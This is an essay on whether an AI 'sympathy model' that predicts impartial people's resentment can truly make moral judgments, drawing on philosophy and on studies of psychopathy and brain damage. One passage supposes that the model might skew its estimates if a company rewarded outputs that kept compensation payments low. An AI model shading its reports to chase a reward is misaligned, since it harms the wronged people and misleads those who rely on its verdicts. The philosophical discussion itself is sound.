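In *The Language of Morals* (1952), the philosopher R. M. Hare pointed out that people sometimes use moral words in "inverted commas" (quotation marks). A teenager who complains that his aunt has invited only "good" people to dinner means people whom others call good. *The Externalist and the Amoralist* (Lenman, 1999) describes such a judgment as a sociological claim about what people conventionally consider good. Philosophers who think moral judgments must motivate use this idea to explain the amoralist, who sorts right from wrong like everybody else but doesn't care about the difference. On their account, the amoralist is only reporting what others think. The model's "That was wrong" seems to be a similar report, but about what people would feel.

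Lenman allows that an amoralist may apply a society's moral code better than the people who accept it, just as an atheist may interpret Scripture better than believers do. But people have less room for eccentricity when they interpret other people's views than when they form their own. In Lenman's example, a man says that the gods are a gang of malevolent tadpoles, which is bizarre but intelligible as a statement of his own religion and makes no sense as an interpretation of St. Paul.

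A colleague who thinks every joke at work is a serious wrong has a strange moral view, and people can argue with her about it, but if the sympathy model predicts a resentment of 9 for every joke, it is just malfunctioning. The model's predictions can contradict actual public opinion but not the informed and impartial people whose feelings it predicts, whereas a moral reformer might disagree with those people too.

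In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith uses a case about color to argue against externalists, who hold that a person can make a moral judgment without being motivated by it. Externalists point out that amoralists, who aren't motivated by morality, apply moral words as reliably as anyone. Michael Smith compares the amoralist to someone blind from birth who has a reliable way of applying color words. Some philosophers would say this person has mastered the word "red". Others think mastery requires having the right visual experiences in suitable conditions, and more examples of correct sorting won't change their minds. Similarly, the amoralist's reliability doesn't show that he has mastered "wrong", unless one assumes that mastering the word doesn't require motivation. Bromwich, in *Motivational Internalism and the Challenge of Amoralism*, quotes Michael Smith's view that amoralists "try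 to make moral judgements but fail".

Comparing the model to a blind person who uses the word "red" undercuts an argument that the model understands "wrong", but it doesn't show that the model lacks that understanding. The comparison gives someone who thinks the blind person has mastered "red" no reason to deny that the model has mastered "wrong".

### Partial understanding

Bromwich gives another reason to doubt that reliable sorting amounts to understanding. The philosopher Tyler Burge imagined a man, whom Bromwich calls Albert, who can pick out sofas as well as anyone but has come to believe that they are works of art or religious artifacts, and that most of them would collapse if anybody sat on them. Albert applies the word correctly but doesn't understand what a sofa is.

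Albert's misunderstanding shows as soon as he talks about sofas, however. Bromwich concedes that an amoralist may say only sensible things about morality. A sympathy model that is also a language model may do the same. It can explain that people who do wrong usually owe an apology, and that the wrongness of an act is a reason not to do it. If it misunderstands the word "wrong", its misunderstanding is not like Albert's.

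The example also supports the model's case, because Albert is mistaken *about sofas*. If he weren't thinking about sofas, he wouldn't disagree with the furniture shop. Sawyer (2014), in *Minds and Morals*, develops this idea into a theory of moral judgment in which people share public concepts but grasp them to different degrees. Two people can both believe that penguins can't fly while disagreeing about what penguins eat, and the one who knows more about penguins has a better grasp of the concept. Sawyer holds that moral concepts work the same way, so a person can make a moral judgment with a concept she only partly understands.

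Sawyer borrows an example from Mark Greenberg. Alice, a libertarian philosopher, convinces herself that fairness is really just equality and has no value. She stops wanting to act fairly and seems to lose any tendency to resent unfairness, but she still classifies procedures as fair or unfair about as accurately as before. An internalist could say that she now uses "fair" to mean only "what other people call fair". Sawyer finds this implausible, because Alice has changed her mind about whether fairness matters, not about what it is.

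This is the best argument that the model judges, but on this argument the model only partly grasps moral concepts. Sawyer's view implies that people who fully grasped them would act on them. Alice also used to resent unfairness, which the model has never done. And her example concerns *fair*, which she can apply while denying that fairness matters. It is harder to imagine someone applying *wrong* while denying that wrongdoing matters.

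Sawyer also holds that having a basic concept requires the right causal relations to the things it applies to. A chemist in a world without water could combine the concepts of hydrogen and oxygen to form the concept H₂O, but Sawyer denies that this would give her the concept *water*. Similarly, a system that had learned only from ratings of resentment might have an exact concept of what disinterested people resent without having the concept *wrong*. But Sawyer includes books and stories among the things that connected her to penguins, and a large language model has learned from many stories about people wronging one another. If reading can help give someone the concept *penguin*, a critic has to explain why it can't do the same for *wrong*.

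### Verdicts that depend on people who feel

Even if the model has the concept of right and wrong, it takes all its verdicts from beings who feel. Lenman shows why this is troubling by imagining a planet called Amorality, whose inhabitants are excellent at discovering moral facts but completely indifferent to them. He finds the story preposterous. One amoralist among people who care makes sense, because she can use "good" to mean whatever they consider good. But if everyone used the word this way, it would mean what others consider that others consider good, and so on without end.

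Suppose three models each have to predict the average of the other two models' outputs for the clerk's case. If all three output 5, they are all correct, but they would also be correct if they all output 0 or 9. Nothing the manager did favors one of these answers over the others. This could become a practical problem if companies trained each new model mostly on older models' ratings.

The sympathy model avoids the regress as long as it predicts what people feel, because the chain then ends with those people, but the objection is that this puts the end outside the model. Lenman also imagines that the aliens don't eat, but study a property that happens to belong to exactly the foods humans find delicious. Their findings would excite human chefs. Yet only human responses connect the property with deliciousness, and Lenman says the aliens can't know, as humans do, that these foods are "yummy".

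If human tastes changed, the aliens' measurements would remain correct but would no longer identify delicious food. Something similar would happen if people stopped minding public humiliation. A clerk who still minded it could protest that everyone had become callous. The model could report how much people's resentment had declined, but it would have no resentment of its own to prompt a protest.

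People may also be wrong from the start. *Good on Twin Earth* (2014) treats moral terms somewhat like names for natural kinds, so that people's particular beliefs don't fix what the terms apply to. Whales were mammals even when most people called them fish. If wrongness is similar, there is still a fact about what is wrong when everybody is mistaken, and people with very different moral views can disagree about the same thing. This is only limited help to the model, because if the people it learned from all shared a mistake that information and impartiality wouldn't correct, a perfect prediction of their feelings would reproduce it.

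Humans depend on others for their moral views too. A new employee at a bank may learn from a training course that insider trading is wrong and feel nothing about it. She still judges that it is wrong, rather than merely reporting the course designer's opinion. Bromwich quotes Burge's observation that the meanings of ordinary words rest on "patterns of deference", which lead back to people whose explanations others accept. If taking a verdict from someone else disqualified a judge, most people would have no views of their own about medical ethics or tax avoidance.

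A critic can answer that the employee depends on others only in part. She knows what it is like to be cheated, and when she hears about a retired couple who sold their shares to a buyer with inside information, she may come to feel resentment herself. The model can never do this. That would be fatal if everyone were like the model, as on Lenman's planet. But among people who feel, it doesn't make a single model's verdicts less reliable, just as a dictionary compiled entirely from other people's usage can still be accurate.

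### The moral microscope

Frank and Klincewicz (2016), in *Metaethics in Context of Engineering Ethical and Moral Systems*, argue that what people can expect from a moral machine depends on whether moral realism is true. Realists believe in moral facts that don't depend on what anyone thinks or feels. They can hope for a machine that detects these facts, as a microscope detects bacteria, and so confirms or refutes human ideas about right and wrong. It might detect effects of moral properties that people are not sensitive enough to notice. It might also lack the human tendency to care less about each victim as the number of victims grows.

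Antirealists think a machine cannot work like a microscope that reveals moral facts, because people project morality onto a neutral world. According to Frank and Klincewicz, antirealists can only expect a machine to form moral judgments as people do, including the flaws. Frank and Klincewicz compare such a machine to a weather forecasting model, which predicts outcomes from inputs and can also produce advice, such as not to go outside.

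The sympathy model forecasts what impartial people would feel. A realist could use it as a moral microscope, an instrument for detecting moral facts, only if those feelings reliably indicate the facts, and even then it would detect the facts only indirectly. But a forecaster is easier to check, because researchers can ask suitable people what they feel. Frank and Klincewicz note that people could test a moral microscope only against their own considered judgments, which raises the question of when to trust the machine over those judgments.

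But Frank and Klincewicz underestimate what an antirealist could gain from a model. If wrongness depends on how informed and impartial people would respond, a model could predict that response even in a dispute where everyone has heard a false rumor or taken a side. It would be right when everyone involved was wrong, without detecting any fact independent of human feeling. Frank and Klincewicz acknowledge that their division between realism and antirealism is simplified, and this theory doesn't fit neatly on either side.

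They also suggest that engineers could begin with the theory that is easiest to implement, which would be one that treats moral judgments as beliefs that need not motivate anyone. But they admit that a theory that is easy to implement may still be wrong about morality.

### Whether a judge must have felt pain

In *Moral zombies*, Véliz (2021) argues that no algorithm without feelings can have moral understanding. Her moral zombies act exactly like human beings, so they give to charity and protect the vulnerable, but they have no experiences. She argues that they are not moral agents, because moral agents must be answerable for what they do, which requires them to respond to moral reasons. To understand a reason such as "you're hurting me", she argues, an agent has to know from experience what pain is.

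If you ask a zombie to stop standing on your foot because it hurts, the zombie will move, but Véliz doubts that it moves for the reason you gave. A robot may offer to carry a stranger's heavy groceries, but in her view the stranger's sore arms are only part of an instruction for the robot, not a reason to help. For a system that feels nothing, values are at most "items on a list", perhaps with numerical weights.

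Véliz doesn't require much experience. Like Adam Smith, she allows that people who have never given birth can feel for a woman in labor, since they know other kinds of pain. She does require sentience, by which she means at least the capacity to feel pleasure and pain. She considers sentience necessary but not sufficient, and thinks emotions such as guilt and compassion may be necessary too. An animal that felt pain but never resentment would be sentient, but would lack the sentiments of Smith's spectator.

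Part of Véliz's argument concerns accuracy. Programmers can't write down all of morality, so they use substitutes, such as telling a system not to make people cry. That rule fails when a child needs a vaccination. The programmers can add an exception, but the system will fail again in the next situation they didn't foresee. This objection is strong against handwritten rules but weaker against a model that learns from many cases, which can predict that nobody will resent the nurse who vaccinates a child even if no programmer has thought about vaccinations. Learned models can still fail in unfamiliar cases, as older ones did when a single word changed the prisoners in a case from wrongfully to rightfully convicted.

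She also warns that if people treat algorithms as moral agents, those who design and use them will escape blame. This is a good reason to hold the company responsible if it fires someone on the model's advice. But it isn't evidence of what the model does or doesn't understand, because the company should be responsible even if it took the advice of a wise and sensitive consultant.

Véliz's central claim about experience is plausible. Someone who has been humiliated knows something about the clerk's situation that isn't in the file. But a person may need this knowledge to appreciate why the verdict matters, and not to reach the right one. The paint sorter can be correct about every sample without knowing why anybody would want red curtains. Véliz's main conclusion is about who can act for moral reasons and take the blame, so it could be true even if the model's verdicts were always accurate.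 But she goes further and says that no agent without sentience will be able to identify ethical problems and respond adequately to them.

### Learning ethics without affect

Peter Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, doesn't think sensitivity to ethical concerns requires humanlike feelings. He describes this sensitivity as a reliable capacity to detect ethically relevant features and respond to them appropriately. In his view, a system could engage in empathic simulation without "reliving the experience" of others if it were good at modeling their internal states and gave intrinsic weight to their goals when making decisions.

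He compares this with translation. A system can render "Où sont les neiges d'antan?" as "Where are the snows of yesteryear?" instead of the clumsy "Where are the snows of previous years?" without feeling nostalgia. The comparison is convincing about word choice, but a skeptic can reply that a reader who has never missed anything doesn't fully understand the line. Véliz would make the same argument about pain.

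In his main argument, Railton suggests that machines might learn ethics in a similar way to children, by observing people and working with them, instead of starting from programmed principles. Children receive rather little explicit instruction in ethics. They watch other people, form expectations and correct them, and gradually learn to represent what others want and believe, even when it differs from their own wants and beliefs. By the age of three or four, they resist a rule from someone in authority if it seems harmful or unfair.

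Railton also thinks that adults' moral intuitions depend on learned models of other people. Over several years, he asked students in his lectures about a runaway trolley that would kill five workers. About 80 percent would divert it to a track where it would kill one person, but about 75 percent would not push a large man off a footbridge to stop it. One explanation is that people react emotionally to killing someone with their own muscles. Railton tested this with a case in which you beckon to a man across the track so that he steps in front of the trolley. Although you never touch him, 60 to 70 percent of the students still said no. But when the gesture was a wave that got the five workers off the track and accidentally lured another man onto it, 70 to 90 percent said yes.

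Most students would trust a roommate less for pushing or beckoning, but not for diverting the trolley or waving. Railton thinks they were asking themselves what kind of person would do such a thing, though he calls these classroom polls only suggestive. If he is right, human intuition relies heavily on prediction, as a sympathy model does. But the students were also predicting their own feelings. If they had to face the victim's family, they expected to feel guilt after diverting the trolley and shame after pushing the man. Railton also thinks that affect helps the brain combine information and redirect attention, memory and motivation together, and that designers may want to copy this function. A system could perhaps do so with functional emotions that it doesn't feel.

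The sympathy model meets only the first of Railton's two conditions. It models people's feelings, but it gives no weight to the clerk's goals, because it makes no decisions. The system that rejects insulting drafts even when this lowers its score comes closer to meeting the second. Véliz would say its concern for the clerk is just another number on a list. Railton can point to governments and universities, which pursue values and keep commitments without a unified consciousness or feelings. His example is only partly convincing, because the people who run a university can feel ashamed when it breaks a promise. An automated company with no staff would be a better test, and Railton and Véliz would disagree about whether it could keep a promise for a moral reason.

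## Moral judgment in people with reduced emotion

Studies of people can't settle the dispute between Véliz and Railton, because everyone who can answer a moral question has feelings. But some people have much weaker emotions than others, or lack particular ones such as guilt. Researchers have put moral questions to psychopathic offenders, to patients with damage to a part of the brain that social emotions depend on, and to people who have trouble recognizing their own feelings. If moral judgment requires emotion, their judgments should differ from other people's.

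### Psychopathy and the two kinds of rules

Psychopathy is a set of personality traits including superficial charm, dishonesty, poor impulse control, and a lack of empathy and guilt. In 1995 the psychologist James Blair tested whether psychopaths can tell moral rules from conventional ones, as children do when they say a teacher may permit talking in class but not hitting. According to *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies*, his participants were patients in psychiatric hospitals who were legally classified as having Psychopathic Disorder.

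The philosopher Neil Levy explains in *Psychopaths and blame* that the psychopaths in Blair's small sample tended to deny that any transgression was acceptable, whoever permitted it. For example, according to Cima, Tonnaer and Hauser's *Psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care* (2010), adult psychopaths typically consider wearing pajamas to a restaurant as forbidden as hitting a waiter for no reason.

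Nichols's theory that feelings back moral rules explains this well. Someone who doesn't feel for the waiter has no basis for treating the rule against violence differently from the rule against pajamas. Yet the patients' mistake was to be too strict about pajamas rather than too lenient about violence. Patients who hope to leave the hospital also have a good reason to condemn every act they are asked about.

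Eyal Aharoni, Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and Kent Kiehl tried to remove that reason in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs* (2012) by giving 109 imprisoned offenders a forced-choice version of the task, in which condemning everything no longer helped. An offender's IQ predicted how well he did, but his total psychopathy score did not. Some components of psychopathy did predict performance, and Levy notes that offenders with more of the emotional traits did worse. Aharoni and his colleagues conclude only that there is too little evidence to say that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong. Their study removes much of the support that Blair's gave to Nichols, but the result for the emotional traits still gives him some support.

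Cima and colleagues point out that psychopathic adults call most transgressions forbidden while psychopathic juveniles call most of them permissible, and that it is unclear why a lack of emotion would have opposite effects at different ages. Both groups answered questions written for children.

### Harming one person to save several

Most later studies used dilemmas like the runaway trolley. Psychologists call a dilemma "personal" if the act involves direct physical harm, such as pushing a man off a footbridge to stop the trolley, and "impersonal" if the harm is less direct, as when someone diverts the trolley. Joshua Greene proposes that people accept diverting the trolley more readily because the thought of pushing someone causes a strong aversion, which outweighs the calculation that five lives are more than one. If he is right, people with weaker emotions should be more willing to push.

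Cima and colleagues gave 21 such dilemmas to 14 psychopathic offenders, 23 other offenders and 35 healthy men in the Netherlands. They also gave the participants a stressful task, which significantly raised levels of the stress hormone cortisol in every group except the psychopaths. All three groups accepted impersonal harm more often than personal harm, and their judgments did not differ significantly. The researchers concluded that psychopaths know what is right and wrong but don't care.

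With 14 psychopaths, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. The psychopaths had the highest average acceptance of the three groups in 8 of the 11 personal dilemmas where the harm would benefit other people. In four dilemmas, they accepted the harm 20 to 40 percentage points more often. Cima and colleagues also acknowledge that the psychopaths may have kept whatever kind or amount of emotion the task requires.

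Another possibility is that people decide without emotion whether an act is wrong, and emotion then adjusts how wrong they think it is. Yes-or-no questions would reveal little of this adjustment. Smith's spectator also has to judge correctly how wrong an act is.

*Do Psychopathic Individuals Possess a Misaligned Moral Compass* (Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld, 2016) combined 23 studies with 4,376 participants. The correlation between psychopathy and unusual moral judgment was .14, so differences in psychopathy account for about 2 percent of the variation in the answers. The correlation was .18 in published studies, while in unpublished ones it was .03 and not significant. Most samples were students or members of the public, so these figures describe mildly psychopathic people better than they describe convicted psychopaths.

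In the dilemmas, Marshall and colleagues scored willingness to sacrifice one person for several as a sign of abnormal judgment. A kind and sincere utilitarian, who thinks people should do whatever produces the most welfare overall, would therefore score as badly as a callous person who doesn't mind killing. The other measures in the main analysis dealt with the reasons people give. For those measures, the correlation was only .10 and not significant.

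A smaller analysis covered six studies of which considerations people regard as morally relevant. People with stronger psychopathic traits gave less weight to whether someone suffers harm (a correlation of −.26), but they also gave somewhat less weight to fairness, purity and authority. Marshall and colleagues conclude that psychopaths have no pronounced, general deficit in moral judgment.

Many of these studies asked "Would you do it?" rather than "Is it acceptable?" A person who says he would push the man may be describing himself accurately without approving of it. Tassy and colleagues asked 102 students both questions in *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*. Students with more psychopathic traits were more willing to sacrifice someone but no more likely to call the sacrifice acceptable.

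The dilemmas are also very different from the office case. *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* argues that they test abstract principles, which a person can apply without feeling anything, and don't test judgments about causing distress. When the researchers separated distress from physical harm, they found that psychopathy did affect moral judgment. If this holds up, normal answers to trolley dilemmas don't show that a judge without sympathy would recognize what the manager did to the clerk.

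All of these participants gave their own views, whereas the sympathy model predicts other people's. *Beyond Trolleyology*, a 2024 review, describes a study that compared the two tasks by asking American participants either whether they found an action acceptable or whether society would. The results suggest that psychopathy is associated with both different personal standards and a different understanding of society's standards. So less caring people may also be worse at predicting what others condemn, though a correlation doesn't show that caring less is the cause.

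### People who cannot name their feelings

People with alexithymia, a personality trait, have difficulty identifying and describing their own emotions. In *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia*, Patil and Silani (2014) had 331 Italian speakers complete an online questionnaire about the trait. The participants also rated how morally appropriate it would be to push the man off the footbridge and to divert toxic fumes from a room with five patients to a room with one. On a scale from 1 to 7, pushing the man averaged 2.51 and diverting the fumes 4.56.

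Each additional point on the alexithymia questionnaire raised the odds of a higher rating for pushing by 2.5 percent. The average participant scored about 45, and a score of 61 or higher counts as alexithymic. That 16-point difference multiplies the odds by 1.025¹⁶, or about 1.5.

Patil and Silani attribute the effect to lower empathic concern, the tendency to feel warmth and compassion for others. People with more empathic concern rated pushing as less appropriate. A separate measure of how readily people adopt others' points of view did not predict their ratings. If their explanation is right, it is a problem for the sympathy model, which is good at representing other people's points of view but has no compassion for them.

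The evidence for it is weak, though. Patil and Silani expected alexithymia to affect only the footbridge case, where the harm is more upsetting. But the odds also rose by 1.7 percent per point in the fumes case, which narrowly missed statistical significance and is close to the 2.5 percent in the footbridge case. Only a tiny share of the effect ran through empathic concern. Only 30 participants scored high enough to count as alexithymic, and people with higher scores reported *more* personal distress when others were in trouble, so they do have feelings, though they may be confused about them.

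### Brain damage in adulthood

The ventromedial prefrontal cortex is in the lower middle of the front of the brain. People who suffer damage to it as adults usually keep their intelligence and their knowledge of social rules, but lose much of their capacity for compassion, shame and guilt. They are closer than psychopaths to a judge who once had feelings and lost them.

In 1991 Jeffrey Saver and Antonio Damasio described a patient who had suffered such damage at 35. Their study is one of 27 that Lloyd, Montoya and colleagues (2021) review in *Unravelling moral cognition in acquired brain injury*. Saver and Damasio gave him the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's moral interview, which presents dilemmas, such as whether a man should steal a drug to save his dying wife, and scores the reasons a person gives. People at the lowest of Kohlberg's three levels reason from punishment and their own interests,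 those at the second from authority and the expectations of others, and those at the third from universal principles. The patient scored between the second and third levels, and most healthy people never reach the third. He could therefore still reason about morality in an interview at least as well as most people.

The best-known study of this kind, *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (Koenigs, Young and colleagues, 2007), compared six patients who had acquired prefrontal damage in adulthood with 12 people who had damage elsewhere in the brain and 12 healthy people. When the six patients looked at disturbing pictures, their skin did not show the usual changes in electrical conductance, a bodily sign of emotion. Relatives' reports and interviews indicated severe losses of empathy, embarrassment and guilt in five of them and milder losses in the sixth.

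Everyone answered questions about 50 scenarios. The patients answered normally in the 18 that had nothing to do with morality and the 11 that involved impersonal harm. The other 21 involved personal harm. In 8 of these, almost all healthy people rejected the proposed action, such as abandoning a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it. The patients rejected all 8 actions too.

The patients differed only in the 13 scenarios on which healthy people disagreed with one another, such as one about smothering a baby to save a group of people. In these scenarios, the patients' odds of accepting the harm were 4.7 times those of healthy people. If a healthy person had a 20 percent chance of accepting it, a patient would have a 54 percent chance. In all 13 scenarios, a larger share of the patients accepted the harm than of either comparison group.

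Greene's explanation alone doesn't account for this, because people rated the actions in the 8 easy scenarios as emotionally charged as those in the other 13. Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients relied on explicit rules they still knew. In the easy cases, the rule against harming people is enough to decide the answer. In the hard ones, it conflicts with the rule to save as many people as possible, and without an aversion to the killing, the patients tended to follow the second rule. Adam Smith's furious man also knows the rules without being moved by them, but the patients had nothing to gain by breaking them.

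Cima and colleagues doubt this explanation because nobody has shown how losing guilt or embarrassment would change answers to only this class of dilemmas. The question was again "Would you do it?", so the patients may have differed more in what they would do than in what they considered right.

*Prefrontal Damage Impairs Judgment of Intent* (2010), by Liane Young and colleagues, later reported a problem in simpler cases. Nine patients with adult-onset damage were asked to judge plain wrongs such as attempted murder. According to Lloyd and colleagues, the patients judged failed attempts to harm less severely than healthy people did, and accidental harm more severely. If the manager had planned to humiliate the clerk but the microphone failed, these patients would presumably be too lenient with him. This is a serious failing in a spectator, because Smith's sense of demerit depends on rejecting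 the motives behind an action.

However, it may not be an emotional failing. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* concludes from a range of studies that such patients have trouble considering anything remote from what they currently perceive, including the future effects of their actions and other people's intentions. A language model that can infer and weigh intentions need not have that problem just because it also lacks guilt.

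The patients are also far from emotionless. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and if the other refuses, neither gets anything. Koenigs and a colleague found that patients with this damage refused unfair offers unusually often, which they attributed to poorly controlled anger. This exception is important for Smith's account because resentment is the passion by which the spectator judges wrongs. The patients may have lost most of their guilt but still feel strong resentment, at least when they are wronged themselves.

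### Brain damage in childhood

People seem to recover less well from prefrontal damage when it happens early in life, although with other brain damage the young often recover better than adults. In 1999 Steven Anderson and colleagues described two young adults who had suffered prefrontal damage at the ages of 3 and 15 months. Both had normal intelligence, caring parents and well-behaved siblings, but they stole, lied constantly and showed no remorse. Lloyd and colleagues list the two patients' answers in Kohlberg's interview at the lowest level, at which people think mainly about avoiding punishment. They list the answers of a patient from another study, who had suffered frontal damage at the age of seven, at the same level.

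Bradley Taber-Thomas and colleagues made a more direct comparison in 2014. They studied eight people with ventromedial damage from the age of 16 or earlier and nine with early damage elsewhere in the brain, according to Ulu's *Egocentric, Thief and/or murderer* (2014). They compared both groups with the patients and healthy people from Koenigs and colleagues' experiment. The University of Iowa's *UI study suggests that the ventromedial prefrontal cortex is critical* (2014) describes three kinds of moral scenario they used.

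| Scenario | Example | Damage in adulthood | Damage in childhood or adolescence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking a moral rule for one's own benefit | Harming an annoying boss | Rarely accepted, as in healthy people | Accepted more often |
| Breaking a rule to help others, without direct violence | Lying to save people from physical harm | Usually accepted, as in healthy people | Usually accepted, as in healthy people |
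| Directly harming one person to save several | Smothering a crying baby to save a group | Accepted more often | Accepted more often |

People injured before the age of five accepted the selfish actions most often, followed by those injured between 8 and 17. Taber-Thomas and colleagues also reanalyzed data on prisoners and found that psychopaths accepted such actions more often than other prisoners. Cima and colleagues had found no such difference, but used only three self-serving dilemmas.

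The University of Iowa explains the effect of early damage by how children learn. A child who grabs a toy sees the other child's reaction, perhaps gets a scolding from a parent, and so learns to find such behavior unpleasant. A child with early damage doesn't learn this, whereas someone injured at 40 learned it before the injury. Erik Asp, who worked on the study, says that damage no longer affects judgments about basic self-interest "once the basic rules are laid down".

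This suggests that people need emotion more to acquire some kinds of moral judgment than to exercise them, but eight patients are too few to establish that. They were also younger when tested (17 to 37) than the patients with adult damage (43 to 66). And *Behavioral effects of congenital ventromedial prefrontal cortex malformation* raises the possibility that other parts of the brain need this one to develop normally. Early damage might then disrupt much more than emotion. For example, a person who has never learned to foresee consequences would have trouble learning morality even with normal feelings.

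### Sentimentalist and rationalist readings

Prinz and Nichols see psychopathy as a natural experiment that supports their view, because people who lack certain emotions also seem to lack a proper understanding of moral rules. When psychopaths give the right answers, Prinz can say that they are using moral words in inverted commas, to report what others condemn. This may be true, but if every right answer from a psychopath counts as mere reporting, right answers can never be evidence against the theory. Prinz needs some independent sign that psychopaths don't understand what they say. Blair's experiment seemed to provide one, which is why Aharoni and his colleagues' result matters so much.

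Rationalists, who think moral judgment depends mainly on reasoning, can explain psychopathy too. The philosopher Heidi Maibom argues that psychopaths have defects in practical reasoning, such as failing to adapt their plans to their goals. Joshua May emphasizes their problems with attention and learning, and thinks their moral judgment is less abnormal than sentimentalists suppose. The role of IQ in the forced-choice task fits this reading. But someone who never feels fear may learn badly from mistakes because of it, so a defect in reasoning could still have an emotional cause.

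Autism is a developmental condition that can make it hard to work out what others are thinking and feeling. In 2002 the philosopher Jeanette Kennett argued that many autistic people have trouble empathizing but are highly conscientious, often because they want to act consistently and for good reasons. If so, a lack of empathy cannot be what is wrong with psychopaths. Kennett thinks psychopaths lack this concern for reasons. She understands that concern in the spirit of Immanuel Kant, who held that morality rests on reason and not on sympathy.

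The argument works against the view that a moral person must be good at imagining other people's feelings, but it is less effective against the view that a moral person must *have* feelings. An autistic man may fail to notice that a colleague is upset and still be very sorry when she tells him, whereas a skilled swindler notices at once and feels nothing. The sympathy model resembles the swindler in this respect, though it has no motive to defraud her, so the decency of many autistic people is no evidence that the model would be a good judge.

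### Judging without being moved

The philosopher Adina Roskies uses the patients with adult brain damage to argue against motivational internalism. In *Are ethical judgments intrinsically motivational* (2003), she argues that internalists can weaken their view until it is no longer interesting, for example by saying only that moral judgments motivate fully rational people. If they instead claim that every moral judgment motivates the person who makes it, she argues, the patients are counterexamples. The patients say what one ought to do and apparently believe it, but they behave as if it made no difference to them, and their bodies don't show the usual signs of emotion.

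An internalist can respond that the patients are still slightly motivated. Their behavior doesn't rule this out, because stronger motives may always outweigh a weak one. Another response is to deny that the patients have moral beliefs, as the philosopher Michael Cholbi does. Roskies (2006) replies in *Patients With Ventromedial Frontal Damage Have Moral Beliefs* that Cholbi cannot explain the patients' behavior without crediting them with such beliefs.

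The reply to Cholbi is easy to accept when the injury occurs in adulthood. Suppose a woman of 45 has long believed that cheating is wrong. After an operation for a tumor, she still says so in the same words and gives the same reasons, but she no longer feels bad when she cheats. Like Alice, the philosopher in Sawyer's example who stops caring about fairness, she seems to have lost the concern and kept the belief.

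If Roskies is right, a judge doesn't have to be motivated when making a moral judgment. That removes one objection to the sympathy model, but the model, unlike the woman, has never cared about what is wrong. She learned what "wrong" means while she still cared, and her years of caring are a large part of why it seems natural to credit her with the belief now. People injured in infancy would be a closer comparison to the model, but their answers are not normal enough to support the same argument.

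### Learning from people who feel

The patients injured as adults are weaker evidence for the model than they first seem. They handle clear cases normally by relying on rules they learned when their feelings were intact, much as Smith thought people rely on rules derived from earlier feelings. The model has also learned from feelings, but only from other people's.

Anderson's two patients, who were injured early in life, are a reason not to take this too far. They grew up among people with normal feelings and heard the same praise and blame as their siblings. Many people tried and failed to teach them right from wrong, so hearing the judgments of people who feel is apparently not enough for a human being to learn the difference.

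The model, however, can learn from its mistakes without minding them, whereas a scolding teaches a child only if she minds it. When the model predicts 2 for the clerk's case and the onlookers say 5, the training procedure changes its internal numbers so that the next prediction will be closer. If early damage prevents moral learning because feedback no longer feels bad, a system that learns without feeling anything may escape the problem. The failure of these patients therefore doesn't show that the model will fail.

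The model also has less occasion to make the kind of mistake the patients made. Those with early damage accepted helpful lies as readily as anyone, so they seem to have had some regard for other people's welfare, but they went wrong when it conflicted with their own advantage. A model that only estimates the onlookers' resentment has no personal interest to protect, such as escaping an annoying boss or evading taxes. This would change if the company rewarded the model for estimates that kept compensation payments low.

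The hard cases are more worrying, because even patients with decades of normal moral experience gave unusual answers to them. Emotion may still contribute at the moment of judgment when the rules conflict. But the model, unlike the patients, can learn directly how people respond to dilemmas about crying babies. It would have to work out its own answer, as the patients did, only in a hard case that resembled nothing in its training data.

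A further study could ask the patients to predict other people's answers, as the model does. They would answer the 13 divisive scenarios for themselves and also estimate what share of healthy people would say yes. If their estimates were accurate but their own answers were still unusual, that would suggest a person can predict the responses of people who feel without sharing their feelings at the time. If their estimates were wrong in the same direction as their answers, that would suggest people use their own reactions to predict those of others. Humans would then need emotion even to report a verdict, though a model trained on other people's responses might not.

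## Experiments that change people's emotions while they judge

Patients with brain damage differ from healthy people in more than their emotions, so their unusual answers may have other causes. Psychologists can partly avoid this problem by randomly assigning some healthy people to feel disgusted, amused or calmer than usual, and comparing their moral judgments with other people's. *The emotional basis of moral judgments* (Prinz, 2006) bases its claim that emotions are both necessary and sufficient for moral judgment partly on such experiments.

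The evidence may support weaker claims than that. Suppose a colleague condemns the manager for mocking the clerk. Emotion *accompanies* her judgment if she is angry at about the same time. It *influences* her judgment if less anger would have made her less severe. It is *sufficient* if her anger would have made her condemn the manager even for something innocent, and *necessary* if she could not have condemned him without it. Only necessity would stop a sympathy model from being a judge, and establishing the other three claims would not bring a researcher any closer to establishing necessity.

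### Emotions that accompany judgments

In *An fMRI investigation of emotional engagement in moral judgment* (2001), Joshua Greene and colleagues ran two experiments that measured people's brain activity while they considered moral dilemmas. Brain areas associated with emotion were more active for personal dilemmas, such as whether to push a man off a footbridge, than for impersonal ones. Greene and his colleagues argued that these differences in emotion influence people's judgments.

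The measurements support only the first claim. Strohminger (2017), in *Four Unwarranted Assumptions about the Role of Emotion in Moral Judgment*, points out that an emotion detected in this way may have no effect on the judgment, and may come after it. The personal dilemmas also differ from the others in content, so the direct violence in them might cause both the emotion and the verdict.

Questionnaires have a similar limitation. *Specificity Versus Generality* (Donner, Azaad and colleagues, 2022) combined studies with 72,443 participants and found a correlation of .23 between how easily people feel disgust and how immoral they consider various acts. But strict people may feel disgust more often because they notice more dirty kitchens and uncollected dog mess. *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?* (Landy and Goodwin, 2015) had already raised this possibility about earlier studies.

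Disgust may not be the main emotion involved. Kayyal, Pochedly and colleagues (2015), in *On the limits of the relation of disgust to judgments of immorality*, collected ratings of 40 scenarios from 400 people. Judgments of immorality correlated with negative emotions in general, and especially with anger. When the researchers controlled for anger, the correlation with disgust was only .22. They suspect that people often say "disgusting" when they are angry or dislike what someone did. This matters for Adam Smith's theory because his spectator condemns the manager by sharing the clerk's resentment, which is much closer to anger than to disgust.

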